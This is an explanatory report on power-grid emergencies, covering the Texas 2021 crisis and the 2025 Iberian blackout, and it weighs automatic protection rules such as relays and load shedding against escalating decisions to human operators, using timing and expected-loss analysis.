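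Setting the ordinary relays to trip sooner would also have carried risks. FERC and NERC considered what might have happened if another large generator had failed and the first automatic stage had operated in full. The relays would have cut 5% of load on top of the manual cuts, and frequency or local voltage might have risen far enough to trip more generators. Only a detailed simulation could show how far the damage would have spread.

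Better information would also have helped the operators. ERCOT learned afterwards that the reserve figures on its screens were sometimes out of date because some companies had been slow to update them for their generators. Most of the gas production and processing facilities that investigators surveyed had no protection from manual load shedding. ERCOT did not choose which circuits to cut, and did not foresee that its orders would cut power to facilities that supplied gas to power stations. FERC and NERC conclude that these cuts contributed to the fuel shortage, but they could not separate their effect from that of power cuts caused by the weather.

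The neighbouring grids also faced shortages, and their operators used discretion that would be hard to write into a rule. At 4:17 a.m., overloaded lines gave MISO grounds to curtail power flowing to the Southwest Power Pool, the grid north of Texas. The curtailment would also have reduced imports into Texas. MISO's operators knew that both grids were in an emergency, so they worked with a neighbour to the east, which took some wind generators offline to relieve the lines. MISO put off the curtailment until 7:30.

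FERC and NERC judged that the operators had applied their emergency measures correctly. The operators prevented a collapse, but the shortage continued, and ERCOT shed load for almost three days, reaching a peak of 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died during the event, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

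### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the whole of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. ENTSO-E's briefing on the final report, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), presents the panel's conclusions, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* covers them in more detail. The panel called the blackout the first of its kind in Europe because excessive voltage drove the cascade.

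| Time | Event | Automatic or human |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Operators in Spain and France damp two episodes of oscillation | Human |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and voltage rises | Automatic plant controls |
| 12:32:57 | Protection disconnects a transformer near Granada, and with it 355 MW of generation | Automatic |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz | Automatic |
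| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces | Automatic |
| From 12:33:19 | The peninsula falls out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding operates | Automatic |
| 12:33:21 | Protection opens the alternating-current lines to France | Automatic |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses | Automatic |

The oscillations were rhythmic swings in power and voltage. The panel traced the first episode, with a swing about once every 1.6 seconds, to power-electronic equipment in southern Spain. In the second, large parts of the European grid swung against each other about once every five seconds. Operators reduced exports and reconnected lines inside Spain, and the swings died down.

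These measures also raised the voltage because they spread less power over more lines, and lightly loaded lines supply reactive power. By 12:32 the voltage was still within limits, but the grid had less capacity to absorb a further rise.

Shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage, could have provided some of that capacity. Operators in Spain switched them by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when voltage dipped, and had not reconnected them. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. The panel found that the operators could not connect the rest soon enough because each switching decision took time to process.

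The operators had been making such decisions all morning. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link. EPRI notes that control-room software typically checks the grid for hidden risks every five to fifteen minutes, so after several quick changes its latest result may be out of date. EPRI could not establish which tools the Spanish control room had or what they showed.

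### How fixed rules added to the cascade

Spanish rules required most renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. For example, a solar plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 units at 50 MW, even if the voltage were already too high. After 12:32:00, many plants cut their output and so absorbed less reactive power. Small rooftop systems also disconnected, so their owners drew more power from the grid. This changed the flows on the transmission lines again and raised the voltage further.

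The first large plants disconnected 57 seconds later. They had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and triggered more. The panel found that some plants had overvoltage protection set below the limit in the rules, and that some tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief peak pass. Spain also allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, but some generators were required to stay connected only up to that voltage, which left little or no margin between permitted operation and disconnection.

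Investigators could not always tell whether a plant had disconnected correctly, because some plant owners had no fault recordings and poorly synchronised clocks made the exact order of events uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the investigating panel on both problems.

The automatic load shedding worked as designed. It responded to the fall in frequency that followed the loss of generation, but high voltage had caused that loss. Agora Energiewende, a German energy think tank, notes that the load shedding raised the voltage further. Cutting off customers removes equipment that absorbs reactive power and leaves the lines more lightly loaded. So load shedding, which would have helped in Texas, did not stop this cascade and probably made the voltage problem worse.

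More inertia would not have saved the grid either, since Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with the rest of Europe when the panel simulated it. Other simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

### Red Eléctrica's account

Red Eléctrica, the Spanish system operator, holds the generators mainly responsible. It stated in a June 2025 report that its reactors had operated correctly but could not replace the voltage control that generators were required to provide (Red Eléctrica, 2025). A reactor absorbs a fixed amount of reactive power when connected, whereas a generator can adjust its reactive power continuously as voltage changes.

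After the panel published its final report, Red Eléctrica (2026) said it had not failed. It counted at least nine incorrect disconnections of generation while transmission voltage was within its operating limit. Operators run the grid so that it can survive any single failure, and Red Eléctrica argued that no such standard covers nine failures. It also cited simulations by panel participants from outside the company, which indicated that the blackout would not have happened if certain conventional power stations had absorbed more reactive power.

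The panel's findings support much of this account. Several conventional power stations provided less voltage control than the rules required, although the rules didn't specify how quickly they had to respond or penalize them for falling short. But the panel also listed the manual operation of the reactors among the causes. The voltage was "within its limit" partly because Spain's limit was unusually high. The panel explicitly left liability to national authorities, so its report does not clear Red Eléctrica or the generating companies.

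EPRI's review puts more weight on the system operator's choices. EPRI notes that the number of large power stations scheduled to control voltage that day was the lowest of 2025, and that nobody replaced one that became unavailable the night before. It also asks why operators did not start hydroelectric plants, which can begin generating quickly and help steady the grid. Iberdrola and Endesa, which have power stations in Spain, paid for EPRI's work and had an interest in the outcome. Red Eléctrica says the final report does not list the company's scheduling among the causes.

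Operators could have made a difference earlier in the day. Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025) reports that Spain's deputy prime minister, Sara Aagesen, said earlier action on voltage could have avoided the point of no return. Once voltage began its final rise, operators had less than a minute before the first large disconnection.

### The panel's recommendations

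The panel recommended that system operators control shunt reactors automatically. Automatic reactors could have switched during the 57 seconds before the first large disconnection, but the simulations Power Magazine describes concern reactive power reserves in general and do not show that automatic reactors alone would have been enough. The panel also wants renewable plants to adjust their reactive power in response to voltage wherever possible. It recommended lowering Spain's normal voltage limit to 420 kV and having grid operators check the protection settings of power plants.

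The panel recommended that defence plans include measures that detect rapid changes in voltage and respond before the usual protection fails. It also recommended changes to load shedding. A district with many solar panels may be sending power to the grid, and disconnecting it would then make a shortage worse. Relays could check the direction of the power flow first and leave such a district connected. Operators would need live information about these flows. The panel also wants operators to practise for emergencies with distribution companies and power producers.

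These recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor them. Spain's system operator, Red Eléctrica, has begun to authorise renewable plants to control voltage, according to Cambridge's Energy Policy Research Group (EPRG, 2026). Red Eléctrica says that many of the recommendations are already in place or in progress in Spain, and that it will study whether the rest are feasible.

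## When is there time to ask a person?

In Texas in 2021, operators had nine minutes below 59.4 Hz before generators would start to disconnect. In Spain in 2025, they had less than a minute between the final rise in voltage and the first large disconnection, too little to bring in reactors that they switched by hand. An automated system can usefully put a decision to a person only if

time until harm > time to detect + time to notify + time to decide + time to execute.

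The time until harm is counted to the last moment when the action would still work, which comes before the damage. If a grid will collapse in 60 seconds and a remedy needs 15 seconds to work, the remedy must start within 45 seconds.

ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets out the same comparison as a timeline. It starts when a plant first needs protection and continues through the alarm, the operators' diagnosis and their action. The operators must finish before the last moment when starting the safety system would still make the plant safe. Engineers model the fault to find how much time is available, and analyse the operators' tasks, or watch operators in a simulator or at work, to find how much time they need.

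The condition has to hold again for each new failure. An operator who needs ten minutes to recover from one failure can handle two that are an hour apart, but not two within five minutes. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, notes that the British grid standard's term "major system fault" includes a sequence of events too fast for anyone to secure the grid between them. Bell, an engineer at the University of Strathclyde, wrote the review for Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator. NESO, the National Energy System Operator, runs the British grid.

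### A sudden loss of generation

When a power station disconnects, the energy stored in the remaining machines determines how fast frequency begins to fall. Let Ek be their kinetic energy at the normal frequency, f0. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so at frequency f the machines hold

E = Ek × (f / f0)².

If generators suddenly supply less power than customers draw, the machines make up the shortfall, ΔP, from this store. The stored energy therefore shrinks at the rate ΔP. Because of the square, a 2% loss of energy lowers the frequency by only about 1%, which puts a factor of two in the result:

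initial rate of frequency change = f0 × ΔP / (2 × Ek).

Suppose a 50 Hz grid stores 200 gigawatt-seconds (GW·s) in its rotating machines and loses 2 GW of generation. Its frequency starts to fall at 50 × 2 / (2 × 200) = 0.25 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it reaches 49 Hz, where load shedding starts in continental Europe, in about four seconds. By then the machines have released about 4% of their stored energy. With half the stored energy, the frequency would reach 49 Hz in about two seconds.

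There is no time to ask a person on either grid. The operator's screen updates only every few seconds, so frequency could reach 49 Hz before the screen shows any change.

Governors and batteries respond within those seconds, so frequency falls more slowly than the formula predicts and usually stops well above 49 Hz. The formula also treats the grid as a single machine. Bell notes that frequency changes at different rates in different places just after a disturbance, so relays may operate in one region and not in another. The four-second estimate is accurate enough to show that there is no time for a telephone call, but it is too rough to use for relay settings.

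Policy partly determines how much energy a grid stores. When relays cut off customers in Britain on 9 August 2019, the grid held about 210 GVA·s (equivalent here to GW·s). NESO pays power stations to change their output when necessary to keep the total above a minimum. The minimum has already fallen from 140 to 120 GVA·s, and Ofgem approved a further reduction to 110 and then 102 in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026). The table uses the formula to show how long frequency would take to fall from 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz, where British load shedding begins, after a loss of 2 GW if nothing responded.

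| Stored energy | Initial fall | Time to reach 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 140 GVA·s | 0.36 Hz per second | 3.4 seconds |
| 120 GVA·s | 0.42 Hz per second | 2.9 seconds |
| 102 GVA·s | 0.49 Hz per second | 2.4 seconds |

NESO estimates that the latest reduction in minimum inertia will save up to £96 million a year. To compensate, it will buy another 200 MW of a fast automatic service that batteries can provide. NESO maintains that the lower minimum does not materially increase the risk. Bell broadly agrees that the minimum can be lowered without undue risk, since any large enough store of energy will do if the grid can draw on it quickly enough.

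The change gives the automatic response less time to work, but operators had no time to intervene at 140 GVA·s either. If the automatic response stops the fall, operators may then have minutes to decide what to do next.

### Minutes and hours

An overloaded line heats up gradually, so it can carry more than its continuous rating for a while. In Bell's example, a line is loaded above that rating but within its 20-minute rating, so the operator has 20 minutes to bring the flow back within the continuous rating by hand. If she takes one minute to notice the alarm and four to check the data and choose a remedy, and the generators take five to change their output, she has ten minutes to spare. But a relay may disconnect the line sooner, as one did with the overloaded Sammis–Star line in Ohio in 2003.

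When a forecast at noon shows a power shortage at 6 p.m., the operator has time to consult several people and check the forecast. But each remedy has its own deadline. If a reserve power station takes four hours to start, she has to call it by 2 p.m., but she can wait until shortly before the shortage to order customers disconnected. If she puts off every decision until the evening, she will have only the most drastic measures left.

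A slow emergency can still fail the time condition if nobody detects it, as in Ohio, where the control room's alarms had stopped working.

### How long people take

Nuclear regulators allow operators far more time than a sudden loss of generation would give them. ONR expects a plant to need no human action for about 30 minutes after the operators learn that a safety system has to act. For faults that develop faster, safety systems should start automatically. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose guidance ONR quotes, suggests allowing at least 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions out in the plant.

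ONR starts the clock when the operators receive the indication, while the association of western European nuclear regulators starts it at the event that caused the trouble. If the alarm comes five minutes after the event, operators have 25 minutes under the European rule and 30 under ONR's.

The 30-minute figure is a design principle, meant to make designers build safety systems that can work unaided for long enough, for example by providing enough cooling water. ONR states that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, a time that would differ between events and plants. The principle is based on the reasoning that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms without yet understanding the situation.

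ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already attending to the load, has few possible faults to consider and always responds by stopping the crane. A grid operator with a clear alarm and one prepared command is in a similar position. A grid operator who first has to work out whether the measurements are wrong is closer to the reactor operator, and a designer should not assume that she will answer in seconds.

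American nuclear standards have also used time to divide work between people and machines. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a General Electric conference paper, the 1984 standard ANS-58.8 set simple timing requirements for deciding whether an operator could start a safety system or it had to start automatically. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers how to calculate, validate and keep track of the time manual actions require.

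Chemical and oil plants apply the same idea to alarms. The International Electrotechnical Commission's alarm standard, IEC 62682 (IEC, 2022), has clauses on the allowable response time and the threshold at which consequences begin. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, an article on a consultancy's website, gives 10 to 15 minutes as a typical minimum for a response from the control room, and considerably longer if someone has to go out into the plant. These figures are also planning assumptions.

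Published response times from grid control rooms are hard to find, but the Texas emergency of 2021 gives some idea. ERCOT's larger orders to shed load needed several minutes to take full effect, even though the highest alert had been in force for at least half an hour and the companies receiving the orders had already carried out earlier ones. Responding to a surprise during a quiet shift would probably take longer.

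### Weighing delay against needless action

Asking a person can be the worse choice even when there is enough time, since the operator may refuse a necessary action. It can also be the better choice when time is short, because the alarm may be false. ONR warns that available time is never the only influence on how well operators perform, and may not be the main one.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures*, a paper in NASA's archive, offers a way to compare a person with a machine at detecting failures. It calculates the expected value of each choice from their rates of missed failures and false alarms, the costs and benefits of the outcomes, and the probability of a failure in the first place. A similar calculation can compare acting at once with asking first, if it also allows for delay. It needs six quantities:

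- p is the probability that the emergency is real when the system proposes to act.
- h is the probability that, in a real emergency, harm comes before the answer.
- m is the probability that the operator wrongly refuses a needed action.
- a is the probability that the operator wrongly approves a needless one.
- F is the cost of a false action.
- M is the cost of a missed action.

If the system acts at once, it loses something only when the emergency is not real. Its expected loss is

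(1 − p) × F.

If it asks, it can lose in both cases. In a real emergency, harm may come first, or the operator may answer in time but refuse. In a false alarm, she may approve an action that nobody needed. The expected loss is

p × [h + (1 − h) × m] × M + (1 − p) × a × F.

The comparison assumes that the system does nothing if the operator stays silent, that an immediate action always works, and that asking has no downside in itself.

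Suppose that half the alarms are real (p = 0.5), that a missed action is three times as bad as a needless one (M = 3, F = 1), and that the operator wrongly refuses 5% of needed actions (m = 0.05) and wrongly approves 20% of needless ones (a = 0.2). Acting at once then has an expected loss of 0.5. If harm comes before the answer in 10% of real emergencies (h = 0.1), asking is better, with an expected loss of about 0.32. At 40%, asking has an expected loss of about 0.75, so acting at once is better. The expected losses are equal when h is about 0.23.

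This limit depends heavily on the cost of a missed action. The next table changes M and leaves the other numbers as they are.

| Cost of a missed action (M), where a false one costs 1 | Asking is better while h is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 16 or more | Asking is never better |

When M is 16, asking an operator would be no improvement even if she always answered in time, because her 5% rate of wrong refusals would do as much harm as she prevented by stopping needless actions. When M is 1, asking is worthwhile even if the answer comes too late in three out of four real emergencies.

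The share of alarms that are real can matter just as much. If M is 3 but only one alarm in ten is real, acting at once has an expected loss of 0.9. Asking reduces this to 0.48, even if every answer in a real emergency comes too late, because the operator still stops most of the needless actions. Ignoring the alarm has an expected loss of only 0.3, so an alarm this poor should trigger nothing until engineers have improved it.

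A slower answer can also be better than a faster one. Suppose a hurried operator approves 80% of needless actions, and harm comes before her answer in only 5% of real emergencies. If the other inputs keep their original values, the expected loss is about 0.55, which is worse than acting without asking her. If she takes longer, and harm comes first in 15% of real emergencies but she approves only 20% of needless actions, the expected loss falls to about 0.39. A very short deadline may therefore delay action without improving the decision much.

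### Quantities that are rarely known

Precise numbers are unnecessary at the extremes. After a sudden loss of generation, h is close to 1 and a missed action could cause a blackout. Before a forecast shortage, h is close to 0. The numbers matter most in emergencies that leave between tens of seconds and a few minutes to act, but most of them are uncertain in that range.

For rare events, p is hard to estimate because there are few cases to count. NESO calculated that, with a minimum of 120 GVA·s, frequency would fall below 49.2 Hz once in 7.3 years, or once in 23 years with the extra battery response. Bell found that NESO had considered mostly reasonable factors but had not shown clearly enough how it arrived at its probabilities. Ofgem refused to approve the plan in December 2025 and accepted it in May 2026, after NESO supplied more evidence.

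p also depends on how often the alarm is false, so even a sound estimate of how often emergencies occur is not enough to calculate it. If a detector catches every real event and gives one false alarm a year, about 4% of its alarms are real when real events occur once in 23 years, and 12% when they occur once in 7.3 years.

To estimate h, a designer needs to know how widely response times vary, not just their average. If operators take ten seconds on average and harm comes after twenty, one answer in five may still come too late. That would make h 0.2, close to the limit in the first example. Drills can supply such data, although operators who expect a drill may answer faster than they would in a real emergency.

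The available figures for m are mostly assumptions. *Item B-17*, a 1982 evaluation by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period of an emergency and once in 1,000 later, and that automatic controls fail once in 10,000. The NRC called the uncertainties very large and thought a more detailed analysis might change its cost-benefit result by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. It closed the issue in 2000 without requiring more automation, citing improvements such as better training, simulators and emergency procedures.

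Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), is more cautious about alarms that rely on an operator's response. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* says the lower of two classes of safety alarm reduces risk by a factor of up to 10, which implies that the alarm and the operator together fail at least one time in ten. The 5% in the example lies between this rate and the NRC's figure for early actions. Neither source measured grid operators, and neither figure shows how often people approve an action they should have refused.

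The harm from losing supply is uncertain too. Bell notes that the value of a lost supply depends on what customers were using the electricity for, whether they have an alternative and how long the outage lasts. An hour without power may be a nuisance to one household but dangerous to another that relies on medical equipment.

Grid planners do not always weigh cost against probability in this way. Bell describes a class of outcomes so severe that planners defend against them whatever the cause and however unlikely they are. Automatic load shedding is the usual example of such a defence.

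## How strong is the case for hard override rules?

The need for speed explains why relays shed load in a sudden emergency, but not why Texas also uses them for its slower anti-stall cuts. Defenders of fixed rules make four other arguments: engineers can test a rule in advance, it commits grid operators to a painful step that people tend to put off, persuasion can't stop it from taking effect, and others can plan around it because it works the same way every time.

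### Testing a rule before anyone needs it

Engineers can feed a relay thousands of recorded or simulated disturbances and check its response to each. An operator might go through thirty emergency drills in a few years. If a relay or a person fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect record:

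highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of tests without a failure.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. After 30 drills without a failure, it is about 1 in 10, so even a perfect drill record is weak evidence that an operator is reliable.

This calculation holds only for emergencies that resemble the tests, and engineers can test a rule only against situations they have thought of. The relay that disconnected the overloaded Sammis–Star line in 2003 would presumably have passed any test that used a real short circuit. Unlike a relay, an operator with good information may recognise that nobody planned for the situation she faces.

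A situation that surprised the rule's author may well surprise the operator too. Once engineers find a flaw in a rule, they can correct it in every relay that uses it, whereas each new operator has to learn the lesson separately.

### How often protection operates wrongly

Owners do not always find errors before an emergency exposes them. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations in 2024, equal to 5.6% of the number of operations. Misoperations are cases in which protection operated needlessly, too slowly or not at all. The table compares these figures with those for other years and regions. Its western figures for late 2025 come from WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*.

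| Area | Period | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All NERC regions | 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| All NERC regions | 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |
| New York, New England and eastern Canada | 2024 | 1,559 | 191 | 12.3% |
| Western North America | Last quarter of 2025 | 1,223 | 53 | 4.3% |

In Texas the rate rose from 4.6% in 2024 to 6.0% in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026).

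These rates do not give the chance that a relay will fail in an emergency. They leave out the time when relays correctly did nothing, and they rise in a calm year because there are fewer faults to clear. NERC attributes part of the north-eastern increase to a drop in operations, probably because of milder conditions, better tree trimming or new equipment. The 5.6% is also not comparable with the assumed error rates of nuclear operators, which count failures per demand.

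NERC links 43% of the 2024 misoperations to human performance: 26% to incorrect settings, 9% to mistakes staff left behind after working on equipment, and 4% each to design and logic errors. Relay failures are the other leading cause. A fixed rule therefore moves much of the human error from the control room to the engineering office and the substation. Staff there have time to check their work, but Texas RE keeps finding errors that better checking procedures should have caught.

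Misoperations matter most when the grid is already in trouble. They occurred in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC analyzed in 2024, and in 46 of 70 the year before. They did not necessarily cause those events, and Texas RE found that they contributed to only one event in its region in 2025. But Oak Ridge National Laboratory notes that misoperations have historically made most cascading outages worse.

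NERC's annual table does not list remedial action schemes separately, so the evidence on them comes mainly from individual incidents. NERC's *Incorrect Field Modification and RAS Operation Lead to Partial System Collapse* (2018) describes one from 9 August 2017. A crew was replacing a switch on a 500 kV line and had installed a temporary bypass to keep the line in service. An incorrect setting activated a protective function that should have been off. When the flow increased, this function tripped the line although there was no fault. The same setting also kept the remedial action scheme from responding as designed to the loss of the line. A large part of the company's grid separated from the rest, customers lost power and generators tripped.

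### Deciding in advance to do something painful

An operator who cuts off a city causes certain and visible harm, and she can rarely prove that a blackout would otherwise have followed. Suppose a disturbance has a 1 in 10 chance of blacking out 20 million people, and disconnecting 500,000 would prevent it. Waiting cuts off 2 million people on average, so disconnecting the 500,000 is the better choice. But nine times out of ten it will have been unnecessary, and the operator will have to defend it. An engineer who sets the threshold years in advance can base it on the average outcome.

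The three blackouts and near-blackouts give this argument only modest support. Ohio's operators failed to shed load in 2003, but they did not know they needed to. In Texas in 2021, operators ordered larger and larger cuts within minutes. The 2003 investigators wanted to protect operators from lawsuits and retaliation, which suggests they took operators' reluctance seriously, but they did not measure it.

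Written instructions can also commit operators in advance, as ERCOT's do when low frequency lasts 25 minutes. Operators' reluctance to act is therefore a good reason to set the threshold beforehand, but a weaker reason to have a relay apply it.

Committing in advance to an automatic response can also let a grid carry more power. *Making Full Use of Transmission Capacity* (Levitt, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a consultants' presentation to FERC staff, recommends remedial action schemes as a quick and affordable way to connect new power stations and large consumers. Suppose two lines that can carry 1,000 MW each bring power from a group of wind farms. Without a scheme, the operator has to limit the total to 1,000 MW so that either line can carry everything if the other fails. With a scheme that instantly disconnects 1,000 MW of wind generation when a line fails, the two lines can carry 2,000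 MW.

The grid then depends on the rule. If the scheme does not act, the surviving line must carry twice its capacity, which could not have happened under the old limit. NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2023) therefore requires most schemes to have enough backup that the grid still meets its performance requirements if one of their components fails.

A hard override rule is also based on the conditions that held when engineers wrote it. *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme in Wyoming that disconnects generators when the grid loses transmission capacity. As new wind farms joined the network, the utility had to update the scheme to keep the grid stable. A scheme that can disconnect only one power station may have too little generation to disconnect on a windy day, when that station is running at low output and wind farms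 supply most of the flow.

### When load shedding disconnects solar panels

Underfrequency load shedding settings can become outdated as residents install solar panels. A district that uses 10 MW on a sunny afternoon may have rooftop panels that produce 14 MW. If a relay disconnects the district, the grid loses the 4 MW that it was exporting. The residents usually lose power too, because most rooftop systems shut down when they are cut off from the grid.

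Suppose ten districts each draw 100 MW in the evening, so their relays can shed 1,000 MW. At noon, six draw 30 MW each and the other four export 50 MW each to the grid. If all ten relays operate during a shortage at noon, they remove 180 MW of demand and 200 MW of supply. All ten districts lose power, and the shortage grows by 20 MW.

Load shedding is South Australia's main defence if the power line linking it to the rest of the Australian grid trips while the state is importing electricity. *Distributed PV Integration*, from the grid engineers' association ESIG, reports that the state had separated from the rest of the grid about once every two years over the previous decade, although planners class such events as too unlikely to guard against in normal operation.

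Australia's energy market operator, AEMO (2020), identified three difficulties with disconnecting demand during a power shortage: rooftop solar leaves less net demand to disconnect, some circuits export power, and some solar systems disconnect themselves during a disturbance, which deepens the shortage.

One remedy is dynamic arming, which blocks a relay while its circuit is exporting. The Office of the Technical Regulator's *Technical Regulator Emergency Standards* (2021) require relays on specified South Australian equipment to measure the direction of power flow at least once every five minutes. In the example, dynamic arming would block four relays and let the other six shed 180 MW. The scheme would no longer worsen the shortage, but it would still shed less than a fifth as much load as it could in the evening. South Australia has therefore also been adding load to the scheme, and limiting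 imports at times when the relays could not make up for losing the link.

The amount of load that relays can shed also depends on where they are installed. AEMO's *Adapting and managing Under Frequency Load Shedding at times of low demand* describes a study for the state of Victoria that considered blocking relays on 66 kV lines, on 22 kV circuits or at individual customers' meters. Suppose a 66 kV line feeds three 22 kV circuits. Two draw 6 MW and 2 MW, and the third exports 10 MW. The line exports 2 MW overall, so a relay at 66 kV would shed nothing. Relays on the separate circuits could still shed 8 MW, but the company would have more devices to buy, set and test.

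### Pressure and faulty measurements

When a relay disconnects circuits automatically, a mayor or a large customer can't phone an operator and ask her to spare one. They have to request an exemption beforehand, when a regulator can compare their request with everyone else's. They can still press the engineers who choose the circuits, but the engineers have time to examine the claim.

A relay also cannot take into account good reasons for holding back, such as the one MISO's operators had when they put off a curtailment during the Texas emergency.

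A relay also acts too quickly for anyone to intervene when its measurement is wrong. If a fuse blows in the circuit that supplies its voltage reading, the relay may treat the missing voltage as a nearby fault. In Texas, 18% of misoperations in 2025 came from "AC systems", the circuits that carry current and voltage readings to the relays.

Operators depend on measurements as well. NERC counted 27 events in 2024 in which a control centre completely lost the ability to monitor or control the grid. In one, staff had replaced a failed satellite clock and misconfigured the time signal. Such failures are rare for any one control room, as the software was available 99.992% of the time over five years. But outages lasted 77 minutes on average, and a relay that measures frequency in its own substation can keep working throughout. The danger of a faulty measurement is therefore a reason to check it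 against an independent one, which an operator who sees only the same reading cannot do.

### Rules with different owners

Because generators in Texas must stay connected for nine minutes at 59.4 Hz, planners know how much time other measures have to raise the frequency. They could not plan as precisely if disconnection depended on an operator's judgement.

Planners need to know every setting that matters, and many are on equipment owned by companies that do not run the grid. Texas RE's summary of a NERC review describes an incident in Virginia in which about 1,500 MW of data-centre load dropped off the grid after a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line. Each data centre may protect itself by no longer drawing grid power when the voltage dips, but when many do this at once, generation suddenly exceeds demand.

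Automatic reclosing, another automatic rule, can add to the problem. After a line trips, reclosing equipment often puts it back in service in case the fault has cleared. If the fault is still there, each attempt causes another voltage dip, which may prompt more data centres to disconnect. The review recommends accounting for this when setting up automatic reclosing.

The Virginia incident caused no significant operating problems, but similar losses of load have continued. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports two cases in 2025 in which data centres cut their load by more than 1,000 MW, and many cases of cuts above 100 MW. NERC proposes to bring large computing loads under mandatory standards.

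An operator could not have prevented these sudden losses, so they are a poor argument for escalation, but they weaken the claim that fixed rules are predictable. A planner can predict what one relay will do, but predicting what thousands will do together requires their settings and a good model of the grid. NERC warns of an "increasing web of rules, algorithms, and interdependencies" in protection and control.

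### What the remedies cost

**Voting among sensors.** A scheme can require two of three relays to agree before it acts, which means the owner has to buy and maintain three relays instead of one. If each relay misses a needed action 1 time in 100 and acts wrongly 1 time in 100, independently of the others, the scheme's rate for each error falls to about 3 in 10,000. If a shared fault also disables all three relays in 1 in 1,000 emergencies, missed actions rise to about 13 in 10,000. Copying a wrong setting into all three relays creates such a fault, and incorrect settings, design errors and logic errors together account for 34% of the misoperations in NERC's data.

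An arming condition, such as "only if the circuit is importing", prevents some harmful actions, but it can also be wrong. If a relay checks the direction of flow every five minutes, cloud can cut solar output and turn an exporting district into an importing one just after a check. The relay then stays blocked for almost five minutes when it could have helped.

Frequency keeps falling during a relay's time delay. The new load-shedding stages in Texas are 0.2 Hz apart, and with the maximum delay the first stage takes two-thirds of a second to disconnect customers. If frequency falls faster than 0.3 Hz per second, it reaches the second stage's threshold before the first stage has had any effect, and the relays may shed more load than necessary. With the minimum delay, this happens only above 0.75 Hz per second, but the relays are more likely to respond to a false reading.

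Limiting how much each scheme can disconnect reduces the damage a single error can do. Suppose four separate schemes of 250 MW each replace one scheme that can disconnect 1,000 MW. If every scheme acts falsely in 1% of harmless disturbances, the average loss is 10 MW per disturbance either way, but four schemes with independent errors will almost never disconnect the full 1,000 MW by mistake. In a real emergency, though, all four have to work to disconnect the full amount. NERC exempts a "limited impact" scheme from the requirement to withstand the failure of a component. To qualify, a scheme must be unable to cause or contribute to a cascade or similar instability, whether it acts by mistake or fails to act.

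Regular reviews of settings catch rules that no longer fit the grid, but a fault can do damage again long before the next review. NERC and WECC's *NERC Petition for PRC-004-WECC-2 Retirement* (2018) describes two disturbances that occurred within 24 hours of each other in the summer of 1996. Both began when the same line flashed over to a tree, and protection on the same piece of equipment misoperated both times.

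WECC later required operators on certain major lines to look for misoperations within 24 hours of a trip. Owners had to remove protection that had acted falsely from service within 22 hours of identifying the error. If the protection had failed to act, they could leave it in service but had to repair or replace it within 20 days. By 2018 newer standards covered the same issues more flexibly, so NERC and WECC asked to retire the rule.

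Each change to a setting can also introduce a new error. Incorrect settings and mistakes left behind after work on equipment caused 35% of the 2024 misoperations, so an owner who changes settings more often without checking them properly could cause more misoperations. NERC recommends a thorough peer review of engineering work, which makes every change slower and more expensive.

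## How well do people decide when a machine asks them?

A fixed rule may cut power to the wrong district because a sensor is faulty or the grid has changed since engineers chose the setting. An operator who has to approve the cut might notice the mistake in time. The case for escalation is that she has knowledge that the automated system lacks.

The operator knows some things that never reach the software. A technician may have phoned to say that a voltage reading has been jumping since the morning, or a water company may have warned that it must refill a reservoir by six o'clock. Engineers could enter such facts into the system, but many matter only for a day, and nobody can list them all beforehand.

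A human operator can reason about a situation that nobody planned for, such as a rise in voltage that frequency relays don't respond to, as long as she has a few minutes.

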